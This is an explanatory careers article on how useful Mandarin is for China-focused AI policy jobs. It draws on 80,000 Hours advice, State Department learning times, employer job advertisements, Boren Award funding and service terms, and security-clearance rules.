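# Mandarin and careers in China-focused AI policy

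## What 80,000 Hours advises and how long Mandarin takes to learn

China-focused AI policy work is research, advice or diplomacy on how China builds, uses and regulates artificial intelligence, and on how other countries should respond. People do this work in governments, AI companies, universities and think tanks such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019 and whose work includes translating Chinese AI documents into English. People planning a career in this field often hear that the ability to read Chinese policy documents, technical papers and news is scarce, as is area expertise (knowledge of China's politics, institutions, economy and history), and that these skills determine who gets the work.

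One prominent source of such advice is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career guidance for people who want their work to do the most good. It has a small stake in the field because CSET's biggest donor also gives money to 80,000 Hours, as Wiblin and Harris (2019) disclosed in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*. This is no obvious reason to oversell Mandarin. The nonprofit's published advice is more qualified than the strong claim, and it varies from page to page.

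### The advice as written

In 2018 Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse put "China specialist" on 80,000 Hours' list of priority career paths. Their guide is still online as *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. They wrote it for people already aligned with effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and reason, how to do the most good), interested in China, and better at the humanities than at quantitative work. It covered AI alongside pandemics, nuclear security and factory farming.

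Todd and Tse wrote that organisations struggled to find people who knew both effective altruism and China in depth. They thought organisations would have found it hard to use the judgements of a fluent China scholar with no connection to the movement, so such a scholar would not have filled the gap.

80,000 Hours is less enthusiastic in its page on AI. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career review it published in 2022 and has since revised, rates the path "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit. 80,000 Hours labels the research behind the review a "shallow investigation", compared with "medium-depth" for the 2018 guide. It also says that the median person on this path will probably have little impact, but argues for pursuing it because there is a small chance of a very large impact and the backup options are decent.

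80,000 Hours expects progress to be difficult without strong Chinese and cultural familiarity, "at least for roles that are based in China", but only four of the nine paths in its review are jobs inside Chinese companies, laboratories, universities or think tanks. For a China analyst at an American or British think tank such as CSET, Mandarin "would be helpful", as would a degree in international relations, China studies or security studies. 80,000 Hours also says that people with strong Mandarin and English have a better chance of success across the whole area. Neither statement suggests that Mandarin is decisive. 80,000 Hours has not investigated China-focused jobs inside Western governments, so its review provides no evidence about how much Mandarin matters for them.

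The target level is less clear. Todd and Tse wrote that the community needed people with "outstanding" written and spoken Chinese. But the goal they set for individual readers was a general understanding of the language and culture, which they thought would probably take at least a year in the country. They may have meant that a few people should be outstanding and the rest merely competent, but they don't say so.

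80,000 Hours' page on the underlying skill, *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, seems similarly inconsistent. It says the best options likely require fluency, such as being able to write a newspaper article about biotechnology in the language. It allows about 18 months of full-time study for Chinese, but adds that learning to write Chinese can take much longer and "isn't clearly worth it". These statements seem to conflict unless "write" in the second means handwriting, since most people type Chinese by spelling out the sound and picking the character. The page doesn't specify which it means. 80,000 Hours also admits there that it knows only a few people who have really tried to gain this skill and isn't sure what success looks like.

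Helen Toner, who helped set up CSET and was its Director of Strategy, told Wiblin and Harris that learning about China was very valuable, but she did not see "China specialist" as a career track in itself. She thought it better to also specialise in an area such as Chinese politics, the economy or military policy.

### Talking is one skill and reading is another

Most of the 2018 advice on language is about conversation. Todd and Tse estimated that a learner can reach conversational fluency in 6 to 18 months of effective full-time study. They guessed that this was probably worth it for anyone who wants a career involving China, even though translation apps were improving. They reasoned that many people in China speak no English, and that speaking Chinese makes it easier to make friends and shows interest in the country.

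Formal Chinese differs a good deal from the spoken language, so 80,000 Hours thought that learning written Chinese "as you might use in business" would take at least several years of hard study. They wrote that it was "much less obvious" whether this would pay off, though some jobs might require it.

Todd and Tse recommend conversational Mandarin with some confidence, as a skill for meeting people. But an AI policy researcher has to read formal written Chinese to learn what a State Council plan commits ministries to, or what China's 2023 rules on generative AI require of a company before launch. Someone who followed the guide and stopped at conversation could still be unable to read the regulations that apply to companies such as DeepSeek.

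None of the three pages gives a figure for reading alone. The 2018 estimate is for written Chinese in business, which includes producing it, and the later page covers only learning to write. Reading should take less time, because recognising a character is easier than producing it from memory. But readers also have to learn the formal vocabulary and compressed grammar, which limits the time saved. The US government is a better source for a reading figure, because it has taught Mandarin to diplomats for decades and tests their speaking and reading separately.

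### Levels, weeks and hours

The government's yardstick is the ILR scale, named after the Interagency Language Roundtable, the federal body that maintains it. A diplomat gets one score for speaking and another for reading, so "3/2" means speaking at level 3 and reading at level 2. GAO's *Foreign Language Proficiency Has Improved, but Efforts to Reduce Gaps Need Evaluation* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, has a summary of the levels, and an older State Department page has more detail on reading at the upper end:

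- **0:** no practical ability.
- **1:** enough for survival, courtesy and travel.
- **2:** routine social life and limited job requirements, on concrete topics.
- **3:** most formal and informal discussion on practical, social and professional topics. In reading, this means ordinary newspaper items, reports, and technical material in one's own field.
- **4:** fluent and accurate use for any professional need, including persuasion and negotiation. In reading, every style the job calls for.
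- **5:** the equal of an educated native speaker.

For policy research, the threshold that matters is level 3 in reading. Below that level, a person can work through a text on a concrete subject with effort, but usually can't understand a ministry's report or a technical standard.

Learners are more likely to have a certificate from the HSK, China's own test for non-native speakers, than an ILR score. The version China introduced in 2010 had six levels, and a 2021 standard extends this to nine. In the six-level version, speaking is a separate exam, so a certificate from the main test is evidence of reading and listening, and a candidate can hold a high-level one while speaking rather badly.

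The learning times come from the Foreign Service Institute, the State Department's training school. The weeks below are from *Language Incentive Pay (LIP)* (2023), a section of the department's staff manual. The class hours are from the institute's website as of January 2021.

| Target (speaking/reading) | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/1 | 32–36 weeks | – | – |
| 2/2 | 44 weeks | 16–20 weeks | 16–20 weeks |
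| 3/3 | 88 weeks (2,200 class hours) | 30 weeks (750 class hours) | 24 weeks (600 class hours) |

Mandarin therefore takes about three times as long as French and a little under four times as long as Spanish. Todd and Tse wrote "about four times" for most European languages, using an older version of the same figures. These are averages, and the institute warns that the time varies with a learner's aptitude and earlier experience with languages.

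The table also shows that reading lags behind speaking. Mandarin students reach level 2 in speaking after 32 to 36 weeks, when their reading is still at level 1, and need another 8 to 12 weeks to reach level 2 in reading. The pay rules in the State Department manual allow for this. Diplomats normally earn the full level-3 bonus for reaching level 3 in both speaking and reading, but since 2017 the department has also paid it in Mandarin and the other hardest languages to people who speak slightly above level 3 and read at level 2. Even an employer that needs Chinese speakers and can pay to train them full-time accepts weaker reading from many of them.

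Class hours also understate total study time. *Comparison of Language Learning Difficulty (Foreign Service Institute)*, a forum copy of an older institute text and so a weak source, reports that students had 25 hours of class a week plus three to four hours a day of directed self-study. *School of Language Studies* (Sawyer and Conners, 2022), a better source, puts language training at eight hours a day, or about 3,500 hours over 88 five-day weeks. The students are also unusual. According to the older text, they are nearly 40 on average, have good language aptitude, already know several other languages, and study in groups of six or fewer.

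Compared with these figures, the 80,000 Hours estimates look reasonable for speaking but unhelpful for reading. Six to 18 months of full-time study takes a learner to somewhere between just below level 2 and just below level 3, which is roughly what people mean by conversational. Todd also reported learning two to three times faster than is typical by living in China, speaking only Chinese and spending as much time as possible in one-on-one conversation. That may well be right, but this method trains speaking, and there is little reason to expect the same speed-up in learning to read a State Council circular.

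### One learner's hours

Helen Toner's own Chinese is a useful check, because Toner later held a senior post at CSET and was candid about the level reached. According to Wiblin and Harris, Toner studied alone for two or three years, then spent nine months in Beijing, studying Chinese for 20 hours a week while researching the Chinese AI scene. Toner arrived with a decent vocabulary on paper but wanted to pause every conversation for a minute to work out a reply. By the end, most basic day-to-day conversations went relatively well. Toner could roughly follow discussions at professional conferences and say simple things, but could not have given a talk or taken a university course taught in Chinese.

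Twenty hours a week for nine months (39 weeks) is 780 hours, if Toner never took a week off. Toner gave no figure for self-study, but a guess of three to five hours a week adds 300 to 800 hours, for a total of about 1,100 to 1,600. If the 20 hours were class time and homework was extra, the total could be around 2,000. The institute's figure for class and self-study together is 3,500 hours, so Toner had done roughly a third to three-fifths of the official course.

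The institute expects students to reach 2/2 halfway through the course. Level 2 covers routine social life and limited job requirements, which fits someone who can handle daily conversation and catch the gist of a conference. The match is loose, because Toner never mentioned a test score and said nothing about reading. Still, Toner's account broadly supports the official estimate, and gives no sign that a bright and motivated person living in Beijing reaches professional Chinese in a fraction of the time.

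This also fits Toner's view that, if Chinese had been the main aim, at least two years in the country would have been ideal (though that can complicate a later security clearance). Two years at 20 hours a week would have added 2,080 hours instead of the 780, and homework would have brought the total close to the full course.

A US Foreign Service employee got further, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). The employee trained full-time in Washington for 44 weeks, studied alone in their spare time for three years while posted in China, and then scored 3/3. GAO found that learners usually move from level 2 to level 3 through a second 44 weeks of training, generally at a school overseas. This employee did the three years of self-study instead of this second course. Both learners spent three to four years on Chinese, and the one who reached professional reading started with a salaried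 year of full-time classes.

Toner advised people without such an employer to start only if they could expect to spend at least six months in the country within the next few years, and to learn the basics before going. Wiblin, the interviewer, reckoned that about 90% of people who take up a language quit before they get any value from it. But Toner's case also shows that partial knowledge of Chinese can be useful. Toner heard about the CSET job while still in Beijing, and thought that even an amateur's grasp of China was a career advantage in Washington because most other people there knew less.

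## Whether employers require Chinese and how scarce it is

The advice to learn Mandarin assumes that China-focused AI policy work requires Chinese and that few candidates know it. CSET is a natural place to start checking the first assumption, because it translates Chinese documents and hires AI policy analysts.

### Who reads Chinese at CSET

CSET needs some staff who read Chinese, but not all of them have to. CSET's *Our Team* lists 56 people, only three of whom have one-line entries that mention China or translation: Ben Murphy, the Translation Manager; Huey-Meei Chang, the Senior China S&T (science and technology) Specialist; and William Hannas, a Lead Analyst who studies Chinese technology transfer. The number who read Chinese is surely higher, because most entries give only a job title. For example, Helen Toner, now the Executive Director, studied Mandarin in Beijing, but her entry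 mentions neither China nor translation.

80,000 Hours cites Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, as observing that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western AI news, while English readers get much less of what appears in Chinese. CSET's translation programme is one attempt to narrow that gap. It also weakens the case for everyone learning Chinese, since one good translation of a ministry's plan serves every analyst and congressional staffer who can't read the original.

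CSET also collects data in bulk. In 2019 Toner told Wiblin and Harris that CSET had split its researchers into an analysis team, which leads projects, and a data science team, which obtains published papers, investment records, job postings and CVs. CSET was betting that intelligence agencies had overlooked much of this material because it was public. More recently, CSET used language models to sort about 3,000 AI contracts from China's military, as Toner described in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025). In a project like that, someone who reads Chinese presumably has to check a sample of the results, but a colleague can then work from the resulting table without knowing the language.

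### What CSET asks of applicants

This division of labour may explain CSET's job advertisements. In mid-2026 CSET was hiring several Research Analysts, with a deadline of 6 July. Two of the three research areas covered Chinese AI. A new area on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) included Chinese efforts to build such systems, and an area on applications of AI included Chinese AI development as it relates to national security.

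Yet CSET neither required nor preferred Chinese. It required a bachelor's degree, at least two years of research and policy analysis, competence with spreadsheets, and familiarity with a statistical tool such as Python or R. It preferred a master's degree, coursework in statistics or a related field, and some SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The job paid $72,000 to $80,000.

CSET also doesn't require Chinese for its *Frontier AI Research Lead*, who will run the frontier AI team and earn between $100,000 and $190,000 depending on seniority. It requires deep familiarity with frontier AI and expertise in at least one of four areas, one of which is Chinese AI research, policy and deployment. So a candidate with no China background could lead a team that investigates Chinese AI, and CSET doesn't ask for the language even from candidates who offer China as their area of expertise.

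CSET had no obvious China or translation vacancy in October 2026 either. Its student research posts were on human–machine teaming, space debris and Project ATLAS. The 80,000 Hours job board files CSET under "China-Western relations", but 80,000 Hours' *Georgetown University, Center for Security and Emerging Technology* listed three open roles, two for research leads and one for a part-time recruiter. CSET clearly employs people for their Chinese, but a Mandarin student who planned around one of those jobs could wait a long time for an opening.

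Toner's emphasis has shifted towards expertise on China. In 2019 she said good research fellows would span the technical and policy sides, and she was happy to take people from security studies, economics, law, history or international relations. She didn't mention Chinese as a hiring criterion, though much of CSET's early work was on competition between the US and China. In 2025, after other think tanks had copied parts of CSET's model, she told ChinaTalk that its "deep expertise on China" set it apart, with specialists covering "everything from language to specific subject matter".

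An organisation can depend on Chinese without requiring it of each new analyst. A skill the advertisement doesn't list can also decide who gets hired. CSET asks applicants to name the research area they want and explain what qualifies them for it. If two people who both know Python apply to work on Chinese AI, the one who can read Chinese policy documents has an advantage. We can't tell from the advertisement how often Chinese decides the hire.

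### Other employers

Elsewhere, employers often require Chinese, and the requirement seems to depend more on what the job-holder will have to read than on whether the topic is China. The clearest evidence comes from employers that advertise some jobs that require Chinese and some that don't.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was hiring for its international team in early 2026. The job posting, *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, distinguishes "China-watching", or working from published Chinese sources, from "strategic thinking" about what countries should do. Strong Mandarin is required for China-watching but not for strategic thinking, and it is "not essential" for the manager who will supervise both.

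One of the pieces IAPS gives as an example of China-watching shows why Chinese matters for this work. It argues that China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan did not include a goal of building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). Because the claim is about what a Chinese government plan leaves out, an analyst who relied on English summaries could easily repeat the error the piece was trying to correct.

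The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, also requires Mandarin for only some internships. Its Asian economics interns, who monitor Chinese companies and their investments abroad, need working Mandarin. For its *Fall Intern* in Asian security and technology, who will follow AI and semiconductors in late 2026, Mandarin is "helpful but not required", even though the tasks may include compiling sources in Chinese. Similarly, RAND (2023) required advanced Mandarin reading of a China defence analyst, but for its *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, research in Chinese is only one of several preferred skills.

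Jobs inside dedicated China programmes usually require the language:

- CSIS's *Program Coordinator & Research Assistant OR Program Manager & Research Associate* (2026) supports the China studies programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The job-holder analyses Chinese documents and handles event correspondence in Chinese, alongside a good deal of calendar and budget work.
- The American Enterprise Institute's *Research Assistant* works on deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan.
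- The Asia Society Policy Institute's *Center for China Analysis, Research Assistant* works mainly from Chinese sources on the military balance in the region, and needs advanced or native Chinese, "especially in reading and translation".
- C4ADS's *State Sponsored Threats Analyst* searches Chinese datasets for a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks.
- China Policy's *analyst interns (remote)* summarise and translate Chinese material for an advisory firm, which includes AI in one of its six subject areas.
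- Rhodium Group's *Research Analyst* must read Chinese newspapers and policy documents quickly enough to pull out the main findings and the nuance, for a firm that advises companies and governments.

The clearest example of a government employer requiring Mandarin is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security risks of trade with China. The Commission requires its *Senior Policy Analyst for the Economics and Trade Team* (2026) to have professional proficiency in Mandarin, including the ability to do original research from Chinese sources. It requires the same of its *Research Assistant/Policy Analyst, Security and Foreign Affairs* (2026), but will waive the requirement for applicants who are exceptional in other respects. It is less strict about its witnesses. Toner, whose Chinese was conversational at best, testified at its 2019 hearing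 on China's pursuit of AI and other technologies.

| Employer and post | Date | Chinese | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, Research Analyst | July 2026 | Not mentioned | $72,000–80,000 |
| IAPS, strategic thinking | Early 2026 | Not required | $61,000–130,000 |
| American Enterprise Institute, technology intern | Autumn 2026 | Preferred ("helpful") | – |
| IAPS, China-watching | Early 2026 | Required (about HSK 4) | $61,000–130,000 |
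| American Enterprise Institute, Taiwan research assistant | 2026 | Required | $50,000–54,000 |
| CSIS, China studies | February 2026 | Required | $57,000–67,000 |
| Asia Society Policy Institute, research assistant | September 2025 | Required | $20 an hour |
| C4ADS, analyst | Undated | Required | $65,000 |
| China Policy, intern | November 2025 | Required (HSK 5) | Unpaid |
| Rhodium Group, Research Analyst | May 2026 | Required | $93,173, typically |
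| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, security | January 2026 | Required, with a waiver | $57,000–90,000 |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, economics | July 2026 | Required | $92,500–126,000 |

These dozen advertisements are a small, unsystematic sample, and they overstate how often AI policy jobs require Chinese, because anyone who looks for China jobs will mostly find the ones that mention the language. Requirements also vary within a single employer. For example, CSIS's *Intern* (2025) advertisement, for a project about Chinese power, listed advanced Mandarin as "strongly preferred" rather than required.

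Most of the jobs that require Chinese focus on party politics, trade or the Chinese military, with AI as at most one topic among many. The IAPS post is the main exception. In about 2024, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, also wanted professional Mandarin reading and listening for a governance post supporting its work in Singapore. There is therefore fairly little evidence that employers insist on Chinese for China-focused AI policy work.

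The required level varies a lot too. China Policy sets a minimum of HSK 5, the second-highest level of the six-level test, but also asks for "near-native-level Chinese", a much higher level. IAPS, the listed employer whose work is most directly about AI, suggests HSK 4 or above and expects that even strong candidates may only partly understand a Chinese policy document without a dictionary or machine translation. This is probably well below the professional reading level that takes diplomats 88 weeks of full-time training to reach.

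Whatever level of Chinese a job requires, employers may test it. IAPS tests whether applicants can read Chinese policy documents, RAND reserved the right to set a language test, and the American Enterprise Institute gave interviewees for an earlier research post a Chinese exam.

### About 100 people, as of 2021

The best-known estimate of supply comes from the 80,000 Hours career review, which estimates that around 100 people work full-time on China–Western coordination on AI safety and governance. 80,000 Hours presents this figure as a rough guess.

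80,000 Hours first guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance. To estimate how many of them worked on China, it looked at two organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with many technology companies as members. In October 2021, it counted three people working on China among their 60 staff, affiliates and fellows. That is 5%, which 80,000 Hours loosened to "less than 10%", giving an estimate of fewer than 100 people.

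Taken at face value, 5% of 1,000 would be 50 people. The figure of 100 was first given as an upper limit, then treated as an estimate a paragraph later. The sample is also tiny, and the two organisations weren't chosen at random. Even in a random sample of the whole field, three out of 60 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 14%, or roughly 10 to 140 people.

The number is also old, and 80,000 Hours describes a field that has grown since, with Chinese universities and state-backed institutes now publishing on AI safety. Coordination is narrower than China-focused AI policy work as a whole. For example, an analyst who studies Chinese military AI to help the Pentagon respond to it may not count as working on coordination.

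But the bigger problem is that the estimate covers only people doing the job, not everyone who could do it. If only 100 people work on something, there may be a shortage of candidates or there may be few posts. 80,000 Hours gives some reason to suspect that posts are few. It is unsure how many full-time China staff the research groups it recommends can take on, warns that full-time work translating AI documents could be hard to find, and thinks leading US and British AI companies rarely advertise policy jobs that focus on China. In 2019, Toner described the wider field of AI and security as hard to enter because there were few jobs, but easy in the sense that very few people had both technical and security skills.

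### Plenty of people read Chinese

Around a billion people can read Chinese, which is an obvious objection to calling the skill scarce. Many of them also have excellent English and a degree from a Western university. The Asia Society and C4ADS both say that native Chinese is welcome, so an American who has spent three years reaching a decent reading level is competing with people who grew up with the language.

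There is little sign that employers pay extra for Chinese, as they presumably would if it were scarce in itself. IAPS uses the same pay scale for its China-watchers and its strategists. The Commission advertises the same salaries whether or not it waives the Mandarin requirement. AEI's Taiwan assistant, who must know Mandarin, earns about $20,000 less than a CSET analyst who doesn't need it, but the comparison is unfair because CSET wants two years' experience and AEI will take a new graduate. Think tanks also tend to set pay by grade, so the lack of a premium is only weak evidence against a shortage.

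The usual reply is that many people know Chinese, but few combine it with the other qualifications these jobs need. An employer may want someone who reads Chinese, writes English well enough to brief a senator, understands both policy and machine learning, and has the legal right to do the job. The legal requirement rules out many native speakers. The Commission takes only US citizens who are eligible for a Top Secret clearance. CSET won't sponsor a work visa, and Rhodium and the Asia Society want people who can already work in the United States. China Policy, by contrast, turns away candidates based in North America. IAPS can hire in most countries.

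This reply is weaker for heritage speakers, who grew up with Chinese at home in an English-speaking country. A Chinese American with US citizenship meets the nationality rule and may already speak better Mandarin than most graduates of a language programme. But many heritage speakers never learned to read formal Chinese, and close family ties to China can complicate a security clearance.

The technical part of the combination does seem scarce, or at least did in 2019, when Toner described a real lack of people who knew machine learning in some detail and could also talk to an undersecretary of defense in that person's own terms. The shortage Toner described did not involve Chinese. Requiring Chinese as well would shrink the pool further, but that matters only if employers need all these skills in one person. CSET's job advertisements suggest that it is willing to spread them across a team.

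Even employers that require Mandarin also want other expertise, which supports Toner's advice against being only a "China specialist" (though she acknowledged that some roles depend entirely on understanding China). For its senior economics post, the Commission wants knowledge of at least five of ten listed subjects, from export controls to China's banking system, and three years' work on China-related economic and trade issues. The Asia Society wants experience of research on Chinese military or regional security questions, and C4ADS wants proven investigative work. A fluent reader of Chinese without such expertise would struggle to get any of these jobs. Someone who knows AI policy well and has reached about HSK 4 could plausibly apply to IAPS now.

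## Boren Awards, other funding and security clearances

Diplomats are paid while they learn Chinese, but most other learners have to find their own funding. American students can apply for the Boren Awards, undergraduate scholarships and graduate fellowships that fund language study in exchange for federal service. The Defense Language and National Security Education Office (DLNSEO), part of the Pentagon, runs them under the National Security Education Program (NSEP).

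### What a Boren Award pays for

Only US citizens can apply for a Boren Award, and they can't use it in a country where they also hold citizenship. Undergraduates must be enrolled at an American college by the deadline, while graduate students can be enrolled or still applying. Beginners can apply because there is no minimum level for Mandarin. Federal employees have to resign before the funding starts. For the current cycle, UNH's *Boren Awards* lists national deadlines of 20 January 2027 for fellowships and 27 January for scholarships, but universities often set earlier ones.

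Applicants need a study plan built around language study for the whole funded period. USC tells its students to summarise the plan in 250 words. Applicants also have to explain how their chosen country, language and field relate to US national security. NSEP includes public health and economic stability in national security, so a student of Chinese AI regulation should have little trouble making the case. According to the Boren Awards website, Mandarin applicants should also name a back-up programme in a second country.

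The maximum award depends on the length of stay, according to DLNSEO's *Boren Awards*:

- $25,000 for 25–52 weeks, the length the programme prefers
- $12,500 for 12–24 weeks
- $8,000 for 8–11 weeks, for undergraduates in science and technology subjects only

Graduate students can get another $5,000 for a summer of language study in the United States, which is why some universities, such as LMU, list the graduate maximum as $30,000. The money has to cover flights, housing, insurance and any tuition the home university charges during the year abroad, so tuition at an expensive university could use it all.

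### What recipients owe

Recipients agree to work for the federal government for at least a year, under terms set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Security Education Program (NSEP) and NSEP Service Agreement* (2016). Graduate fellows whom NSEP funds for more than a year must serve for as long as they were funded, so a fellow who adds a summer course to a full year abroad may owe slightly more than a year. According to DLNSEO's *NSEP Service Requirement*, undergraduate scholars must start within three years of graduating and fellows within two, though further study can postpone the deadline.

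Recipients must first look for work in the Department of War (formerly Defense), Homeland Security, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. If they find nothing there, they can take any federal job with national security responsibilities. That includes jobs at some good places to work on AI policy, such as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on AI chips, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

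As a last resort, a job in American education can count toward the service requirement if it relates to the funded study. NSEP's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires at least 20 applications for government jobs first, and NSEP then decides case by case. A research post at CSET might qualify, since CSET is part of a university. A job at an independent think tank probably wouldn't, unless a federal contract paid for it.

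NSEP doesn't place recipients in jobs, but they must accept any reasonable offer. Those who don't serve have to repay the award, normally within six months of their service deadline. In return for the service commitment, recipients get an advantage in hiring, because agencies with national security responsibilities can appoint them without open competition and make the job permanent after two years.

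In its 2025 annual report, DLNSEO counted 6,130 recipients who had reached their service deadline. Of these, 5,139 (84%) had completed or begun their service, about 9% were in the repayment category, and 4% had received a waiver. These figures go back to 1994, so they are weak evidence about the job market recipients face now.

### The 2025 hiring freeze

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day freeze on federal civilian hiring. Agencies cancelled or paused student internships, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Students seeking jobs in government face challenges due to federal hiring turmoil* (2025). NPR (2025) interviewed a graduate who had wanted to go straight into federal work and had to change plans. The order exempted national security posts, so in principle the freeze did not apply to many of the jobs that Boren recipients look for.

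The Office of Personnel Management's *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* also ended a well-known route into government for people with graduate degrees. The administration shut down USAID, the foreign aid agency, which had accounted for 401 of the 5,588 positions in which NSEP recipients had served.

The best evidence about Boren itself is the number of jobs that federal offices advertise only to NSEP recipients. DLNSEO posted 41 of these in 2025, compared with an average of about 85 a year since 2010. It made 213 new awards that year, and many earlier recipients were still looking for work. The service requirement therefore probably became harder to meet, but DLNSEO doesn't break down completion by year, so it's difficult to say how much harder.

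Recipients who can document their job search can ask for up to two one-year extensions. They can also request a waiver because of a hiring freeze or an unreasonable delay in getting a clearance, though DLNSEO rarely grants them.

Participants in CyberCorps, a similar scholarship for cybersecurity students, told CyberScoop that they feared having to repay upwards of $100,000 because they couldn't find federal jobs. The Office of Personnel Management replied that it had not required anyone to repay. A Boren recipient could owe at most $30,000, which is still a large debt for a new graduate.

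### Who gets an award and where they study

In 2025, 853 students applied for Boren Awards and 213 received them. The success rate was 23% for undergraduates and 30% for graduate students. Mandarin was the most popular language, with 55 recipients. Of these, 51 went to Taiwan, one to Singapore and three to the Defense Language Institute in California. The programme is still running. BYU's *Students Receive Boren Awards to Study Languages Abroad* names four winners for 2026–27, two of them studying Mandarin.

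None of the 55 went to mainland China. None of the programme's recipients went there between 2021 and 2025, while 257 went to Taiwan. China is still on DLNSEO's list of preferred countries, but where recipients can actually go depends on State Department travel advisories. Georgetown University (2022) interviewed a fellow who had first applied to study in Beijing in January 2020 and later went to Taiwan. Georgetown also listed China among its recipients' destinations for 2020–21. Since then, mainland China has in practice been closed to recipients, so it makes sense for applicants to plan on Taiwan.

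Studying in Taiwan has a small drawback for someone who wants to read Chinese AI policy. They have to learn to read both the traditional characters used in Taiwan and the simplified ones used in mainland documents.

### What a funded year achieves

The clearest Mandarin results are for students in the Language Flagship, a sister programme that funds intensive language teaching at American universities and a final "capstone" year, usually abroad. These results are a useful guide to how Boren recipients do, because 23 of the 40 undergraduates who won Boren funding for Mandarin in 2025 were Flagship students.

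Students need ILR level 2 in speaking, level 2 in either reading or listening, and at least 1+ in everything else to start the capstone year. From 2021 to 2025, DLNSEO reported results for 327 Mandarin students. The share reading at level 3 rose from 5% before the capstone year to 43% afterwards. In speaking, 74% reached level 3.

More than half of these students still fell short of professional reading proficiency after years of intensive university courses and a funded year of immersion. The difficulty of Chinese largely explains this, since 80% of Flagship's Russian students reached level 3 in reading. A Boren recipient who starts with less Chinese will probably reach a lower level, though perhaps still high enough for China-watching at IAPS.

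### Other ways to pay

The National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), a think tank, runs the *Chinese Language Fellowship Program (2026-2027)*, which pays for American graduate students to study Chinese full-time for an academic year in Taiwan or China. On its PhD track, students already enrolled in a doctorate can get up to $50,000, twice the Boren maximum for a year abroad. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, funds the program.

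The other well-known options are shorter or don't focus mainly on language. The State Department's Critical Language Scholarship pays for a summer course. Schwarzman Scholars, at Tsinghua University, and the Yenching Academy, at Peking University, are master's programmes in Beijing taught mainly in English. Both are good ways to gain area expertise and meet people, but a student could finish either without being able to read a State Council plan in Chinese.

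| Route | Funding | Length | Chinese needed | Service owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boren Awards | Up to $25,000, plus $5,000 for graduates' summer study | Up to 52 weeks | None | At least a year in federal government |
| Language Flagship capstone | Varies | About a year | ILR 2 in speaking | None, unless combined with Boren or military officer training |
| NBR fellowship, PhD track | Up to $50,000 | Academic year | – | – |
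| Critical Language Scholarship | Course costs | 8–10 weeks | – | None |
| Schwarzman Scholars | Full costs | 1 year | None | None |
| Yenching Academy | Full costs | 1–2 years | None | None |

The terms in the last three rows are long-standing ones, and applicants should check for an open competition before planning around them.

Schwarzman and Yenching accept students of any nationality. For language study, non-Americans can apply for the Huayu Enrichment Scholarship, a monthly stipend from Taiwan's Ministry of Education for foreigners learning Mandarin at a Taiwanese language centre.

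Earlier stages of learning may become harder to fund. *How Trump's Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed* (Blake, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration moved to cancel nearly $70 million of Education Department grants for language and international programmes. Boren and Flagship are defence programmes, so this doesn't cut them directly. But experts told Blake that many university programmes might have to close, and students must reach level 2 somewhere before a Flagship capstone.

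### Time in China and security clearances

Boren pays students to live among Chinese speakers and then requires them to look for work in agencies where many jobs need a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information. Background investigators will ask about the friendships that helped these students improve their Chinese.

The clearance investigation normally starts only after a job offer. NSEP warns that a Secret clearance can take from a few months to more than a year, and that relationships with foreign nationals and long stays abroad can affect how long it takes. Recipients can't apply for jobs during their funded study overseas. Graduate fellows have two years after their degree to start work, so a slow clearance could use up half that time. Some agencies grant an interim clearance or give new staff unclassified work while they wait.

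Toner thought time in China matters less than close and continuing contacts with Chinese nationals. 80,000 Hours says it is unsure how much of an obstacle time in China is.

The official guidelines are closer to Toner's view. Officials assess investigators' findings under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, a 2017 directive with a section on foreign influence. Living abroad is not in itself a disqualifying condition there. The concern is a relationship that creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation, which can include sharing a home with someone. Officials also consider whether the country's government is known to target Americans for sensitive information, which counts against contacts in China. Casual and infrequent contact counts in the applicant's favour, as do deep ties to the United States.

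By this standard, a student who spent a year in Beijing and lost touch with their classmates should have a much easier time getting a clearance than one who never left Washington but has a partner whose parents work for a Chinese ministry. This also affects how to study, because Todd's conversation-heavy method is good for fluency but tends to lead to close friendships, whereas learning to read involves few contacts.

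Time in China doesn't rule people out of federal jobs. Anthony Convertino went to Beijing as a Boren Scholar in 2016 and now advises the Office of the Secretary of War on space policy, including its dealings with China. DLNSEO also helps US citizens who grew up speaking a critical language bring their English up to a professional level for federal careers. The 2025 class had five native Mandarin speakers, four of them from mainland China or Hong Kong. But DLNSEO chose Convertino as a success story, and not every federal job needs a clearance. There seems to be no public count of Boren recipients who were refused a clearance.

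Studying in Taiwan probably lowers the risk, because most of the people a student meets there are not citizens of the People's Republic. But Taiwanese friends are still foreign contacts, and some have family or business on the mainland. The safest option is the Flagship capstone at the Defense Language Institute in California, which DLNSEO offers for students interested in intelligence careers. It had only four graduates in May 2025 and three new students that August.

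Many jobs in China-focused AI policy need no security clearance. Think tanks, universities, advisory firms and AI companies mostly work from public sources. Some defence research and the posts at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission are exceptions. Someone set on a think-tank job can worry less about time in Beijing hurting their chances of a clearance, but they also have less reason to take Boren money, because they would probably have to spend a year in government first.

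Anyone who might want a clearance later should keep a record of their trips, their addresses abroad and the contact details of people they knew there. NSEP strongly recommends this to speed up the clearance process, and the details are much easier to record at the time than to reconstruct years later.

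## Whether years of study pay off when software can translate

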